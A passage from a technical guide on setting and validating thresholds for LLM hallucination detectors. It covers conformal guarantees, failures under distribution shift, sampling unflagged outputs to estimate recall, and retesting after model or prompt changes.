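With a recall of 60% and a target precision of 60%, the false-positive rate can be at most 0.8% if 2% of outputs are wrong, but 4.4% if 10% are. The team should therefore use the base rate from live use rather than the test set's. If it can put numbers on the harm of a missed error and of a false flag, it can instead choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of the two, as Google did for its misuse probes. With either method, it should choose the threshold on one part of the sample and measure the result on another, because the best of many thresholds looks slightly better on the data used to choose it than it really is.

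The silent run is a shadow deployment like the one for misuse detection, and it shows how much work the flags will create. If the product writes 20,000 answers a day and the detector flags 3% of them, reviewers will get 600 cases a day. A company whose reviewers can handle only 200 should find this out before launch. Labelling a random sample from the silent run also lets the team estimate the live base rate, which it could previously only guess from its test data.

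### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold from labelled examples in a way that guarantees a limit on some error rate. They don't assume that scores follow a bell curve or that the detector is calibrated. To limit the share of errors that a detector misses, a team can:

1. Collect n wrong outputs that the detector did not train on. These are the calibration set.
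2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the share of errors it will tolerate missing, and compute k = α(n + 1), rounded down.
4. Flag every new output that scores at least as high as the kth lowest score.

With 99 wrong outputs and α = 10%, k is 10. The next wrong output's score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions relative to the 99 earlier scores. Ten of those positions are below the threshold, so the detector has a 10% chance of missing that output.

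This argument requires the new output and the 99 calibration outputs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering all 100 would not change their joint probability. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 examples, the true miss rate of any one threshold typically differs from 10% by about 3 percentage points.

A team can instead calibrate on correct outputs to limit false alarms. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) does this with several detection scores at once.

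A detector guaranteed to catch most errors can still be of little use if it also flags most good answers. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, calibrated detectors based on text similarity to catch 95% of hallucinations. On RAGTruth, the detector caught 94.5% but also flagged 88% of the good answers. On HaluEval, it caught about the same share and flagged every good answer. GPT-4o-mini, asked to judge the HaluEval answers, caught only 67% of the hallucinations but flagged just 7% of the good answers. Sinha did not test hidden-state probes, but a probe calibrated the same way would also flag most good answers if its scores for right and wrong answers overlapped as much.

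### Guaranteeing the answers that pass

A product may instead need a guarantee that at most a share α of its unflagged answers are wrong. In *Certified by Abstention*, Balaji (2026) tested how well this works with few labels. Seven open models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters answered school maths problems, with 67 to 158 problems per model available for calibration. The procedure accepts the highest-scoring answers only if the calibration data show with 90% confidence that their error rate is below α. Otherwise it gives no threshold, and the product accepts no answers.

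The minimum sample follows from the same arithmetic as the 300 correct outputs. Showing an error rate below 10% with 90% confidence takes

ln(0.10) / ln(0.90) ≈ 21.9

or 22 accepted answers without an error. Balaji's procedure tries up to 20 thresholds, and each extra try is another chance to pass by luck, so each test must use 0.10 / 20 in place of 0.10. This raises the minimum to 51. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, half the permitted rate, it takes about 195.

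Most of the calibration sets were too small for a useful target. When Balaji set a target error rate a quarter below the model's usual one, the procedure found a threshold in no more than 10% of trials for 15 of 21 combinations of model and signal. Hidden-state probes did best. With the best probe, on Qwen3.5-4B, the procedure found a threshold in 62% of trials, and the product could accept 39% of answers on average. With a target of 5% errors, the product couldn't accept even one answer in a thousand with any signal. An improved procedure raised the average share of accepted answers from 5% to 16% at the first target.

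Balaji also warns that such guarantees can be misleading. A trial that gives no threshold counts as a success, because accepting no outputs causes no errors. In one simulation, the procedure gave a threshold in only 0.4% of trials, and 69% of those thresholds missed the target, usually by a small amount. The guarantee still held because these failures were extremely rare across all trials. A team should therefore check how often a method gives a threshold and how often those thresholds fail.

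The guarantees work with suitable data. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) used probes to decide when a reasoning model could stop early. Their error rates on test problems stayed close to the target, and slightly below it for targets of 5 to 15%.

### How the guarantee breaks under shift

A conformal threshold is valid only for data like the calibration data. Balaji applied thresholds calibrated on one benchmark to others. The error rate exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier.

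*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives a limit on how much a shift can raise the share of all outputs that are wrong but pass the threshold. On average over calibration sets, this share can exceed its target by no more than d, the largest change that the shift makes to the probability of any event. Teams rarely know d, but if 5% of traffic is of an entirely new kind and the rest is unchanged, d is at most 5 points, so with a 2% target, the share could reach 7%.

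A detector can miss more errors when the mix of questions changes, even if every type of question is familiar. Suppose a threshold catches 98% of errors on trivia and 82% on maths. If half of all errors come from each, recall is 90%, but if nine in ten come from maths, it falls to 84%. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) found similar swings when they varied the mix of trivia and maths questions put to Llama 3 8B. They made recall steadier by giving more weight to the calibration examples most similar to each new question. This helps only if the calibration set contains similar questions.

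An average error rate can also hide a high error rate in one group of questions. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found that with a single threshold, errors exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials after a moderate change in the mix of groups. Setting a separate threshold for each group fixed this on an easier science exam for two of the three models, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Each group also needed at least 30 calibration examples.

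The same problems affect products that remove doubtful claims from answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, using answers based on supplied references. When the calibration claims came from GPT-4 but an open model wrote the test answers, the share of fully factual answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also fell when the researchers replaced some true claims with convincing false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. Because an empty answer counts as factual, a team should report how many answers still contain any claims.

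A guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) calibrated models that answered alone, then let them read other agents' answers. When the other agents all gave the same wrong answer, conformal prediction produced sets of possible answers that contained the right one only 74% of the time, instead of the guaranteed 90%.

Some methods adjust the threshold continually as they learn which outputs were wrong. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) compares nine methods on medical and maths questions arranged in deliberately difficult orders. A fixed threshold exceeded its error limit in 14 of 16 settings, a standard conformal threshold in 4, and a well-known method that adjusts its threshold in 15. The paper's own method never exceeded the limit, but in 9 of the settings it never acted on an answer. The test also relied on exact automatic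 marking, which most products don't have. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) explains that if a model is wrong far more often than the target allows, any method that makes no assumptions about the data must withhold most answers, however it adjusts its threshold.

### Monitoring scores and labelling a random sample

After launch, the distribution of scores is the easiest thing to monitor because it requires no labels. If a detector normally flags 3% of 10,000 outputs a day, chance alone will keep the count between about 267 and 333 on most days. A jump to 400 means that something has changed, but someone has to label outputs to find out whether the model is making more errors or the detector is flagging more correct answers. Labels are needed even when the count is steady, because both may have changed without affecting the total.

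Reviewers will check flagged outputs anyway, so it is tempting to use only those labels. They give the precision but reveal nothing about recall. Suppose a detector flags 2,000 of 100,000 outputs and 1,200 of the flags are correct. Two very different situations fit these figures:

| | Few missed errors | Many missed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and wrong | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Flagged but correct | 800 | 800 |
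| Not flagged but wrong | 500 | 3,000 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 71% | 29% |

The flagged outputs are identical in both columns, so telling the two cases apart requires labeling a random sample of the 98,000 unflagged outputs. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 5 errors in the first case and 31 in the second.

The team can label a larger share of flagged outputs than of unflagged ones if it corrects for this afterwards. For example, if it labels 200 flagged and 1,000 unflagged outputs, each labelled flagged output might count as 10 outputs and each unflagged one as 98. Recall estimates remain rough when the sample contains few missed errors. If the 1,000 unflagged outputs include exactly 5 errors, recall could be anywhere from about 51% to 88%, even if the precision is known exactly. Combining samples from several weeks narrows this range, as long as nothing important has changed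 in the meantime.

If the team uses a conformal threshold, it can also compare the measured rate with the guaranteed one, and a large gap is a clear warning. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports such a gap for models that predict kidney disease. On records from a different set of patients, the prediction sets contained the correct answer only 22 to 25% of the time, against a target of 90%.

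### Retesting after a change

The detector needs a new test after any change to the model, prompt or documents, even if the probe's code is the same. A model update can alter the hidden states and shift the false positive rate. A new prompt can change the length, format and tone of every answer. Salem and colleagues found that new calibration data could restore their guarantees after a change of prompt. New documents can make old labels wrong. For example, if a shop shortens its refund period, an answer that states the old period is no longer grounded.

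As a first check, the team can run a fixed set of stored texts through the old and new versions of the system and compare the scores. Small differences are normal. Campos and colleagues saw AUROC vary by up to 0.02 when they repeated the same run on different machines. If the differences are larger, the probe or its threshold needs attention.

After a model update, the team has to label a fresh random sample of the new model's answers in addition to running this check. The stored texts contain the old model's mistakes, and the new model may make fewer and different ones. The detector should go back to running silently until it passes on the new sample.
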